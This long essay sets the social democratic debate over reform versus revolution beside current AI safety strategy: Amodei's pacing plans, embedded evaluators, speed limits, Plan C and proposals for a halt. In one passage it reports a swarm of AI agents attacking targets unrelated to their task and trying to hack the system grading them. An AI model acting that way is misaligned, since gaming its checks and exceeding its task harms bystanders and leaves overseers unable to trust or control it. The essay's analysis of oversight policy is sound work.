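Here P is total profit, K is the value of the capital stock, and s is the share of profits that owners invest. Suppose the capital stock is worth 300, profits are 30 a year and owners invest half of them. The economy grows by 5 per cent. If owners become nervous and invest only a fifth, growth falls to 2 per cent.

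Investment can fall without any conspiracy among owners. Each owner decides whether a new factory will be profitable under the new government, and if enough of them doubt it, jobs and tax revenue shrink. Voters then blame whoever is in office, so a workers' party depends on private investment as much as a business party does. The damage can begin before any law changes. On the eve of Italy's 1976 election, when the Communists looked close to power, one industrialist said that he and others should have stayed and fought, "but our money is already in Switzerland".

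Investors sometimes react against policies that benefit the rich. In 2022 they sold British government bonds when Liz Truss's Conservative government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Przeworski told Klemperer that this amazed him, because he had always assumed that markets reacted only against redistribution.

Workers and owners can each hurt the other, so both have reason to bargain. Workers agree to leave profits with the owners, and the owners agree to invest them and use part of the return to raise wages. In Przeworski's model, workers who are already militant and cannot trust the owners' promises do best by claiming all the profits, as Luxemburg wanted. Moderate demands leave workers better off when institutions make those promises reliable.

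Sweden built such institutions over decades. Its supreme court made collective agreements binding in 1916. By 1926, unions and employers could sue each other for unfair bargaining, and in 1938 they centralised bargaining nationally. On this account, Swedish workers became moderate because they had an enforceable deal, and moderation would stop making sense if enforcement failed.

### Which taxes leave investment intact

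Przeworski later found that he had overstated the constraint. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), he and Michael Wallerstein used a formal model to show that once a government has the right taxes and transfers in place, it can divide consumption between workers and owners in almost any way without reducing investment.

A tax that works like this falls on the profits owners take out and spend, and exempts what they reinvest. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent and an investment earns 10 per cent a year. An owner who reinvests 100 of profit gives up 60 of spending, because the tax would have taken the other 40. A year later the investment is worth 110, which leaves 66 to spend after tax. The owner still gains 10 per cent by waiting, so investing is as attractive as it was without the tax.

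The tax discourages investment before it takes effect. If parliament passes it today to start next year, the owner can spend 100 now, tax free, or invest it and have 66 later. Most owners would spend the money or move it abroad. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that some policies that don't reduce investment once they are in force do reduce it while people are expecting them.

The socialist economist Oskar Lange advised any government that meant to nationalise industry to do it all at once and give firm guarantees to all other owners. But he saw that investors would start to panic before the election, because a democratic party has to tell voters what it plans to do and investors hear it too.

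### The transition cost

In his best-known argument, Przeworski grants socialists their main claim, that socialism would make workers better off in the end. Workers might still refuse to move towards it, because incomes would fall before they rose, a drop he called the valley of transition. Incomes would fall because owners would stop investing and the people who took over would have to learn by trial and error how to run the economy.

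An example shows how long the valley can last. Suppose average income is 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year. A break with the system cuts it to 70, after which it grows by 4 per cent a year.

| Years after the break | Income without the break | Income with the break |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 |
| 4 | 108 | 82 |
| 9 | 120 | 100 |
| 18 | 143 | 142 |
| 25 | 164 | 187 |

Annual income after the break would catch up with what it would have been otherwise when 70 × 1.04^t = 100 × 1.02^t, which gives t = ln(100/70) / ln(1.04/1.02), or about 18 years. At an election four years after the break, voters would be about a quarter poorer than they would have been without it. Someone aged 50 at the start would be 68 before their annual income caught up, and it would take more than thirty years from the break for the extra income to make up for the income lost earlier.

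The result depends heavily on the size of the first drop. If the break cut income only to 90, the lines would cross after five or six years, and a popular government might survive that long. De Kadt accepts most of Przeworski's analysis but doubts that the valley is unavoidable. He expects many partial changes to add up, over a long time, to a different system.

Socialist leaders tended to promise that living standards would not fall during the transition to socialism. Allende described a revolution during which the economy would keep growing, and the French left's Common Programme of 1972 opened with a substantial rise in wages. Przeworski thought that leaders who won support with such promises would lose it once living standards fell. But his argument covers only people who judge a change by their income. People have accepted much larger losses in wartime, when they believed the danger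 was real and that others were sharing the burden.

### What lasted

At Godesberg the German party listed the labour movement's gains. Workers who had once worked sixteen hours a day now had the eight-hour day, insurance against unemployment, sickness and old age, paid holidays, and the rights to organise and strike. Some of these gains came from conservatives who wanted to keep workers away from the social democrats. But Przeworski considered social democracy the only force on the left with a long record of reforms in workers' favour.

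Much of the later record is less encouraging. Britain went further than most of western Europe in reversing its post-war settlement, so the figures below are closer to the worst case than to the average.

| Britain | Post-war settlement | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pre-tax income going to the top 1 per cent | About 6 per cent in 1978, down from 17 per cent in 1937 | About 15 per cent in 2007 |
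| Union members | 13.2 million in 1979 | About 6.4 million in 2023 |
| Top rate of income tax on earnings | 83 per cent in 1978 | 40 per cent from 1988 |
| Unemployment | About 2 per cent for most of the 1950s and 1960s | Above 11 per cent in the mid-1980s |
| Public social spending | About 16 per cent of national income in 1980 | About 20 per cent in 2019 |

Crosland was wrong about jobs, since Margaret Thatcher won the elections of 1983 and 1987 with around three million people out of work. He was closer to the truth about services. No government has dared to abolish the National Health Service, and social spending has grown, partly because the population has aged.

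The reforms that Thatcher's governments reversed were mostly the ones that had shifted power: public ownership, strong unions, and full employment. The services that survived had millions of users who could vote and would have noticed losing them. France, too, privatised its nationalised firms but kept the extra week of holiday. This complicates the prediction that reforms erode unless they shift power. A reform that shifts power also gives opponents a reason to attack it, and it may need many beneficiaries to defend it.

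### Three explanations

Crosland argued that the parties stopped trying to abolish capitalism because reform had worked. The political scientist Sheri Berman argues this more broadly in *The Primacy of Politics*. As Riley recounts in *Bernstein's Heirs*, she regards social democracy, rather than liberalism or Marxism, as the real winner of the twentieth century's ideological struggles. She thinks the left lost its will because it forgot that it had won.

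This explains the 1950s well. Wages were rising, conservatives had accepted the welfare state, and delegates at Godesberg could compare West Germany with the communist state next door. It explains much less well why the parties kept retreating when the gains were under attack. Crosland's route to equality also relied on growth, and Griffiths, in *The Future of Socialism sixty years on*, finds that Crosland gave no convincing account of how to achieve equality without it. By 1974 Crosland himself was writing that extreme class inequalities remained and that the economy was in semi-permanent crisis.

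Hallas (1974), a Marxist, seized on that admission in *Socialism Now*, his review of Crosland's last major book. He thought Crosland's circle had never been socialists, and that they had joined Labour to make careers and wanted its theory to match its practice. Other writers on the left think that sincere leaders changed in office, as the sociologist Robert Michels had predicted. Ralph Miliband argues in *Beyond Social Democracy* (Jacobin, 2018) that social democratic leaders put much of their energy into controlling their own members and saved their fiercest attacks for activists to their left.

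Absorption best explains the changes that leaders made before anyone forced them to. In the 1980s social democrats began to speak of a trade-off between equality and efficiency, and Przeworski thought his friend Felipe González, Spain's prime minister, had picked up this language "without thinking very much". But it does not explain why parties with different leaders and histories reached similar positions, or why the Godesberg delegates voted for the change by twenty to one.

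Przeworski's constraints explain that similarity, as well as Mitterrand's retreat within two years of taking office with a parliamentary majority. They also explain why the leaders of Austria, Sweden and Germany wrote to one another in the 1970s, looking for a way round the new limits on redistribution. One attempt was Sweden's wage-earner funds, a plan to gradually transfer company shares to funds run by the unions. The constraints are less useful for explaining the details. *Social Democracy After the Cold War* (Evans and Schmidt, 2012) follows the turn towards market policies in seven places, from Sweden to Québec, whose parties worked in quite different conditions.

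Przeworski wrote in 1985 that social democrats had done about as well as they could have. He said in 2023 that he kept changing his mind about whether the same was true of the years since. He did not know whether they had been forced to give way or had persuaded themselves to, but he thought that since the 1980s they had been "only coping" with problems as they came up.

A sequence of causes fits the evidence better than any single explanation. In the 1950s, success made the parties content to leave private ownership alone. When growth slowed in the 1970s, the parties found that owners could still withhold investment and that they had no plan for responding. Some leaders then gave up more than they had to.

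Bhaskar Sunkara, the founder of the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, thinks regulating capitalism is no longer a viable strategy. In *The Necessity of Revolution* (Catalyst, 2026), a speech he gave in Melbourne that June, he attributes the post-war bargain to conditions that he says will not return. Productivity was rising fast, capital could not easily leave the country, industrial workers were concentrated in large workplaces, and there were few pensioners per working-age person. *Jacobin*'s version, *Reforming Capitalism Is Not Enough* (2026), gives his conclusion in a caption: "At some point, ownership has to change hands."

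Sunkara calls the collapse of reformist socialism a catastrophe even for the revolutionaries who had predicted it. Marx and Kautsky refused to describe a future socialist economy in detail, but Sunkara thinks socialists now have to show in some detail how theirs would work. But the loss of the conditions he lists is a problem for rupture as well as for reform. If money leaves a country more easily than it did in 1960, living standards would probably fall further during a transition to socialism than they would have then.

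### What each explanation predicts for AI safety

None of these writers discussed AI, so what follows is extrapolation. Suppose that in ten years most of the people who once wanted to stop dangerous AI are helping to regulate it.

If campaigners dropped their demand for a halt to AI development because reform had worked, outside assessors should have found AI systems becoming easier to control before the campaigners changed their position. Even then, the campaigners could still be making Crosland's mistake. He judged capitalism during an unusually good period and assumed the conditions would last. A few years without serious problems from models that people can control would be weak evidence about much more capable ones.

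If absorption were the cause instead, the people whose salaries, funding or access came from frontier companies would soften first, without any improvement in safety to justify it, while campaigners without such ties would hold their position. The moderates would also spend more effort restraining protesters than restraining companies.

If constraints were responsible, ties to the companies would matter much less. People would soften their demands as they came closer to power, including politicians who had never taken the industry's money, because a halt would put investment and tax revenue at risk while they were in office. Replacing them would change little, but an agreement binding rival companies and countries would change more because each would lose less by slowing down.

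Przeworski and Wallerstein's result about anticipated taxes also suggests that if a government announced a halt a year in advance, companies would have a reason to train as many powerful models as they could before it began. A halt that took effect immediately would avoid this rush, but it would be hard to arrange in a legislature that debates its laws in public.

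## The case for reform from inside AI companies

Dario Amodei builds AI, which he thinks could cause a catastrophe, because he thinks developers can affect the risk. In the second of his essays on pacing, he argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. If he is right, a careful company may do more good by building AI than by leaving the work to others.

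This covers only the careful company's own models. To reduce the risk from everyone else's, Amodei needs rivals to copy what Anthropic does, and he thinks they will.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls this copying a "race to the top". In the simplest case, Anthropic publishes a safety technique and other companies use it. The process also works through hiring, when a researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted. Amodei asks each such recruit to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because people act separately and nobody has to organise the result.

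This hiring mechanism should work best for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can easily copy. A researcher comparing job offers can check whether a company publishes its test results, but can't easily tell how seriously its managers take them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise practices they care little about, which would mislead rivals about what attracts recruits.

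The evidence for the race to the top is mostly Amodei's own account. In one recent case that fits his account, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and OpenAI did the same within days. But Huamani reports that OpenAI had published its own call for independent assessment shortly before Amodei's essay, so both companies may have been reacting to the same events.

The leading company has the most influence on the others, which gives Anthropic a reason to lead. Amodei admits that this creates a tension, because a leading company also speeds up the whole field. He denies that the "race to the top" means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

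Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also cites Amodei's concession in a footnote that a company in second place can still push others to improve, though less strongly. He thinks Anthropic is in two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top on safety, and is drawing its rivals into both. That is a bad trade if Anthropic's safety practices are still badly inadequate, as he believes. But neither he nor Amodei can say how much more rivals imitate a leader than a runner-up, or how much faster everyone moves because of it.

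### The September plan

By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought that careful building was enough, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had started to speed up the development of better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He feared this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

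His plan had three steps. In the first, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. The precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. The evaluators come first because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without some way to verify it.

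In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. In the third step, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, while recognising that compliance would be hard to verify. The United States would work with China on safety while keeping export controls in place.

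Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Critics can fairly say that the demanding parts of the plan, which would slow anyone down, depended on other people. But no company can coordinate alone. Like the Staffordshire potters of 1863, Anthropic had good reason to want rules that also covered its rivals, so its support for such rules is little evidence of whether it was sincere.

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He thinks technologies develop in whatever direction the money is, and that regulation works by changing where the money is. He doesn't want Amodei to set the pace because Anthropic has commercial incentives too. It was preparing to go public at the time and was talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei also wants laws, so they disagree less about whether to regulate than about how much influence the leading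 company should have over the rules.

Other executives who supported a slowdown had different ideas about who should do the checking. Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, and expected the industry to fund it. Musk wanted competitors to spend a week or two examining each other's new models, because they have the expertise and a motive to find faults. Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the idea of embedded evaluators but said a handful of companies must not control the process.

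On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, gives the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

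### The first embedded evaluators

Anthropic carried out its own commitment quickly. In October it gave equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools to six employees of METR, the organisation that had surveyed the companies' safety policies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic also took on SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

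*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions and that Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of two documents that METR published on 5 November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason for both safety and commercial purposes, and an outsider can't tell how much each counted.

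The other is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which checks one of Anthropic's judgements about its own compliance. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders had seen a company's private evidence, disagreed with its reading of its own rule, and said so publicly. That is more than the 2023 policies offered. But METR could only publish its doubts, and Anthropic still decided what to do next. The evaluators also have access because Anthropic invited them, so by the standard for a structural reform, they have gained knowledge but no secure right to keep getting it.

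### The November essay

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asks for such rights and outlines a law with five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with the law.

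He still opposes a halt because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that people can build AI safely. On the last point, he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The newest idea is the speed limit, which would make a company wait for a set period before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

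The length of the wait limits how quickly models can improve their own successors. If each model has to wait 14 days before it helps to build the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year. With a 90-day wait, there can be at most four. While a new model takes months to build, a 14-day wait would barely slow a company down. It would start to matter if building a model took only weeks, which is the situation Amodei fears, but 26 generations a year could still be far too many for anyone to check properly.

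Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay freed staff to work on security, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped general releases of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

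So far, these steps don't refute the prediction that companies sustain restraint only when something also binds their rivals. The delays are short, and Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement. The pause on releases could become a real test of the prediction if it lasts for months while competitors release new models and take Anthropic's customers.

Mowshowitz supports much of what Amodei proposes. He strongly agrees that states should be free to go further and that companies should stay liable. He also supports three bills Amodei favours that are meant to restrain China, from what he knows of them. He mainly objects to the optimism behind the proposals. He says Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve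 most of the problems with today's models, but he doubts that the same approach will work for much more capable ones.

### Working as a moderate

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for gradual reform on a smaller scale. He looks for measures that AI companies could afford on a small safety budget, and for ways to get them to raise that budget a little. For example, he might ask a company to have a second model check its AI agents' work for sabotage. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he contrasts this with the work of "radicals", who campaign for costly restrictions on AI development.

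He thinks moderate work makes people more accurate, though he agrees with the criticism he often hears that moderates become too friendly to the companies. His audience is company staff who know a great deal about AI and notice when he bluffs. When they find a weak point in an argument, he has to repair it or change his mind. A radical mostly addresses politicians and the public, who know less and pay attention only briefly, so he can repeat a bad argument for years without anyone correcting it. Making specific requests also helps, because a moderate can see whether the company did what it was asked.

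Shlegeris says that the claim gives little reason to think moderates have the better strategy, that he is enthusiastic about many radical projects, and that he hasn't settled on an overall view. He works outside the companies and thinks a job inside one carries substantial risks to a person's judgement. So his argument supports bargaining with companies more than joining them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of a halt, objected in the comments. He pointed to respectable forecasts from around 2021, including one that human-level AI would likely arrive in about 2050 and another that the risk of catastrophe was about 5 per cent. He argued that people who want to seem moderate end up believing whatever sounds moderate. Another commenter replied that moderate strategies don't require moderate beliefs, since someone with extreme views about the danger can still make modest requests.

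The reply is sound but incomplete. The forecasters Yudkowsky criticised were mostly not negotiating with company staff, so their mistakes aren't evidence about the mechanism Shlegeris describes. A different problem is that company employees, his audience, have a stake in whether their company should exist, even though they are well informed about whether a monitoring system works. They will judge an argument for a cheap safeguard more rigorously and more fairly than an argument for closing the company.

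### Influence as a fallback

Scott Alexander's case for keeping safety-minded people inside the leading companies assumes that the better plan, a global pause (Plan A), will probably fail. If governments don't agree to a pause, the fallback is Plan C, in which safety-minded companies use their lead over rivals to work on alignment. Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes the steps in *Contra Scott on SURA*. The safety-minded companies first widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

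As Mowshowitz summarises Alexander, Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for verifying an agreement, while Plan C needs companies whose leaders and staff take alignment seriously. If everyone who cares about alignment quits, the leading companies will be those that care least about it. Alexander therefore objects to SURA, the demand that companies stop regardless of what others do.

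Whether he is right depends on the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global pause has a 20 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 90 per cent chance of ending well, while Plan C has a 50 per cent chance of ending well.

chance of a good outcome = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

More than two thirds of that comes from Plan C. Suppose a campaign for SURA raises the chance of a pause to 25 per cent but cuts Plan C's chance of success by a fifth, because careful people leave the companies. The total falls to about 0.53, so the campaign does harm. But if Plan C had only a 10 per cent chance of working before the campaign, the total would rise from 0.26 to about 0.29. People who expect alignment to fail in a race have little to lose by giving up their influence over it.

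Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's best point is that a pause is the first choice but may well not happen. He disputes the assumption that calls to stop weaken the fallback, and thinks reasonable calls might even strengthen it.

Buterin objects to Plan C itself. He concludes that it differs in tone from the openly nationalist plan for America to build powerful AI first, but is otherwise almost the same. In both, people who are sure of their own goodness race to get ahead of people they distrust. Rivals who are equally sure of their own goodness can reason the same way, so everyone races. In a reply that Pace quotes, Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to arrange one.

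That risk is serious, because companies following Plan C would have to stop when their lead is most valuable. Irving also doubts that a conditional pause is easier to get from a company than a simple one, since the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

Plan C also differs from the race to the top, although people often defend Anthropic with both. The race to the top depends on rivals imitating the leader, while Plan C depends on them staying behind it. A company that shared everything it knew about building safe and useful models would help the race to the top but might damage Plan C.

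### Executives who reject pacing

Some industry leaders think even a coordinated slowdown goes too far. Mark Zuckerberg says each company should make sure its own technology is safe. According to Huamani, Zuckerberg argues that companies have an incentive to develop models safely, face "significant liability" if they cause harm, and can already slow down on their own when they need to. Jensen Huang also wants each company to pace itself until it is confident that the market will appreciate what it releases. He said "the market forces are already there" and saw no need for new laws. Huang had taken this position two days before Amodei's September essay appeared, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

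Zuckerberg is right that a company can act alone, as Anthropic's delays show. Liability and customer pressure also work against ordinary defects, since a company whose product leaks private data can expect lawsuits and cancelled contracts. But neither works well against a disaster that does more damage than the company can pay for, and customers can't switch suppliers after it has happened. Buyers may also be happy with a model whose risks fall on other people. Amodei and Mowshowitz both conclude that liability is necessary but not enough.

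The executives' interests explain less than one might expect. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. But Anthropic would benefit from rules that kept its rivals behind it, so a critic could dismiss Amodei's argument just as easily.

Zuckerberg joined the White House accord and spoke there about layers of auditing and the need to build public confidence. He was willing to let others check Meta's work but opposed an agreement to slow it down.

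### How close this is to Bernstein

Amodei himself draws a comparison with Adam Smith, so the resemblance to Bernstein is an interpretation. The resemblance is strongest on partial measures. Amodei and Shlegeris value each safeguard for the safety it brings now, whatever happens later, much as Bernstein valued factory laws. Bernstein and Amodei also both allow for a break from gradual reform, Bernstein if a minority blocked it and Amodei if safe AI proved impossible.

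Mowshowitz's objection about the two races has the same structure as Luxemburg's about credit. He argues that the success that gives Anthropic its influence over safety also makes everyone build faster.

Alexander is closer to Kautsky. He would prefer a break with the system but supports daily work that goes on without one. Plan C depends on companies recognising the right moment to stop and then stopping. Kautsky's party was not ready to recognise such a moment or act on it, and a frontier company with public shareholders would also have a lot to lose.

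The comparison with Bernstein fails in two ways. First, his reformers were workers and their representatives, who pressured employers from outside through votes and unions, while Amodei runs the company he wants to reform. He can introduce a waiting period without winning an election or a strike, which makes the first steps much easier, but he or a successor can drop it the same way. Second, unlike the reforms Bernstein counted on, Anthropic's safeguards give the people they protect no new means of demanding more. The laws Amodei proposes would have to provide those means.

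Bernstein and Amodei also see the danger differently. Bernstein could be patient because he thought capitalism's crises were becoming milder. If a factory bill failed, his party could bring it back after the next election. Amodei thinks his product is becoming more dangerous as it improves, and he says so publicly. In September he thought AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and major laws often take longer than that to pass.

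## The case for a halt

Dario Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Supporters of a halt reverse the burden of proof and want developers to stop until someone shows how to build AI safely. These supporters disagree about who should stop first and on what terms, and critics often answer one proposal with an objection to another.

### Three proposals

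Governments would have to agree to an international halt. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Coalition members would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to detect cheating. The campaign group PauseAI also wants a treaty. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) calls a global pause Plan A and hopes it would last decades, giving researchers time to work on alignment or on ways to make people more intelligent.

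Alexander uses the term SURA for an unconditional stop, in which one party stops regardless of what the others do. He says its supporters make three demands. Companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if the race goes on without them. Their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. And a country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects other countries, such as China, to continue.

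In a conditional pause, one party stops first and starts again if the others don't follow. Irving wants a frontier company to do this. It would define the pause by its own existing teams and projects, so that it wouldn't have to negotiate a definition beforehand, and would later work with other companies and governments to tighten it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sets out a national version for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

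| Proposal | Who must act | What stops | What restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Governments, above all those of the United States and China | Training of more capable models everywhere | Confidence that researchers can build them safely |
| Unconditional stop | One company, employee or country | That party's own frontier work | Nothing specified if the race continues |
| Conditional pause | One company or country | Its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability experiments | The refusal of others to join |

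An international halt would last only if governments could check on each other. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg 2026) describes one solution, from a Berkeley group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models. Instead, they would make chips that can run approved models but are of little practical use for training new ones, even if stolen. Over time, these would replace most or all of the older chips. The group concludes that such a pause could last at least a decade.

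Its conclusion assumes that world leaders would rather pause than race if they were confident that others were pausing too, or that they would learn of any cheating in time. Monitoring chips can provide that confidence. The parties of the Second International had no such assurance in 1914 that the others would keep their promises to oppose war. But monitoring can't sway a leader who would prefer to race even if everyone else stopped.

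Voters might support a slowdown. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. The poll measured discomfort with the pace before anyone had borne the losses of a slowdown, so it is weak evidence that support would survive them. In November MIRI launched a publicity campaign with a video for cinemas. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, doubts that it will persuade newcomers, because the video shows that extinction would be bad without explaining why superintelligence might cause it.

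### Why stop

Many supporters of a halt start from the claim that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system. If that is true, a careful company that builds one first may cause the same disaster as a careless company. Its extra monitoring and testing would do little more than delay the disaster.

Lifland doesn't go quite that far. He and his colleagues think many years of slowdown would make the risk very small, but one or two years probably wouldn't, even if companies used AI to speed up safety research. They estimate that the 60- to 90-day waiting period Amodei wants in law would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. A longer delay would need China's cooperation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

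The strength of this argument depends on its pessimism about alignment. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, treats AI as a risk that companies can reduce by spending more on monitoring and by delaying when a situation looks dangerous. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.) Mowshowitz respects the pessimists and finds their arguments good but not fully convincing. He also thinks superintelligence could be disastrous even if researchers solve alignment.

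The moral argument for a halt requires less pessimism. Mowshowitz treats stopping as the obvious response to learning that you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, and says you need "a damn good reason" to carry on. Most developers say they carry on because a worse rival will build it if they don't.

Vitalik Buterin rejects that reason on principles he learned from Alexander. In the 2010s Alexander praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", meaning one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for everybody. Buterin thinks Plan C, Alexander's fallback, is the exact opposite of those ideals because racing, like violence, works for anyone. He rates his confidence as medium and thinks anyone more confident than that about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

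Alexander answered with analogies, which Pace quotes. He thinks American party politics is vicious but supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils. He hates war but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and he wouldn't want a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. In each case, he thinks the worse side would win if the better side withdrew.

In a different case from Pace, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had just stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too.

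Pace's case is closer to the AI race, because the better side's own project is dangerous. Ukraine doesn't risk destroying itself by winning, but a company that wins the race to superintelligence could kill everyone if its model is badly aligned. How far rivalry excuses the company therefore depends on how safe its model would be. At a risk of one in a million, rivalry might be a good enough excuse. But in 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and the people who would share that risk have had no say in it. As MIRI's chief executive says in a statement that rcc quotes, "the public never agreed to the risks".

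Supporters also value a stop as a signal. Under Plan C, companies would only promise to pause later, and Irving doubts that they would act on ambiguous evidence. A company that has already stopped has visibly given something up. Lifland wants the United States to pause early partly to show China that the Americans are serious.

The signal is weak if outsiders can't tell a real pause from a convenient gap between projects. After Anthropic announced its six-week delay, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the later stages. Lifland's group estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though the group suspects its model slightly understates the effect. An embedded evaluator could tell rivals exactly what had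 stopped, which would make even a short pause more persuasive.

### The cost of stopping too much

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks her colleagues worry about the wrong mistake when they try to avoid excessive or badly designed regulation. She considers its costs "minuscule" beside those of regulating too little. Bad rules would usually slow AI down by accident, which she also counts as a small harm. She also thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to keep it stopped for an extremely long time. She compares someone who fears this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She admits that the opposing view seems so odd to her that she may be missing something.

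wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, supplies a possible answer. AI has advanced quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and they do so partly because others are doing the same. A pause would break that momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. After that, only the gradual improvement of computer chips would drive progress. wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, has a milder worry, that countries would resume in a worse position than the one they stopped in. He prefers pacing because governments could adjust the speed as they learned more.

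wolajacy's argument shows that a restart could be slow, which is some way from showing that it would never come. Chips would go on improving during the winter and make each later attempt cheaper. A hardwired pause would be harder to reverse, since factories would have to start making training chips again, but that difficulty is also what would stop governments from cheating.

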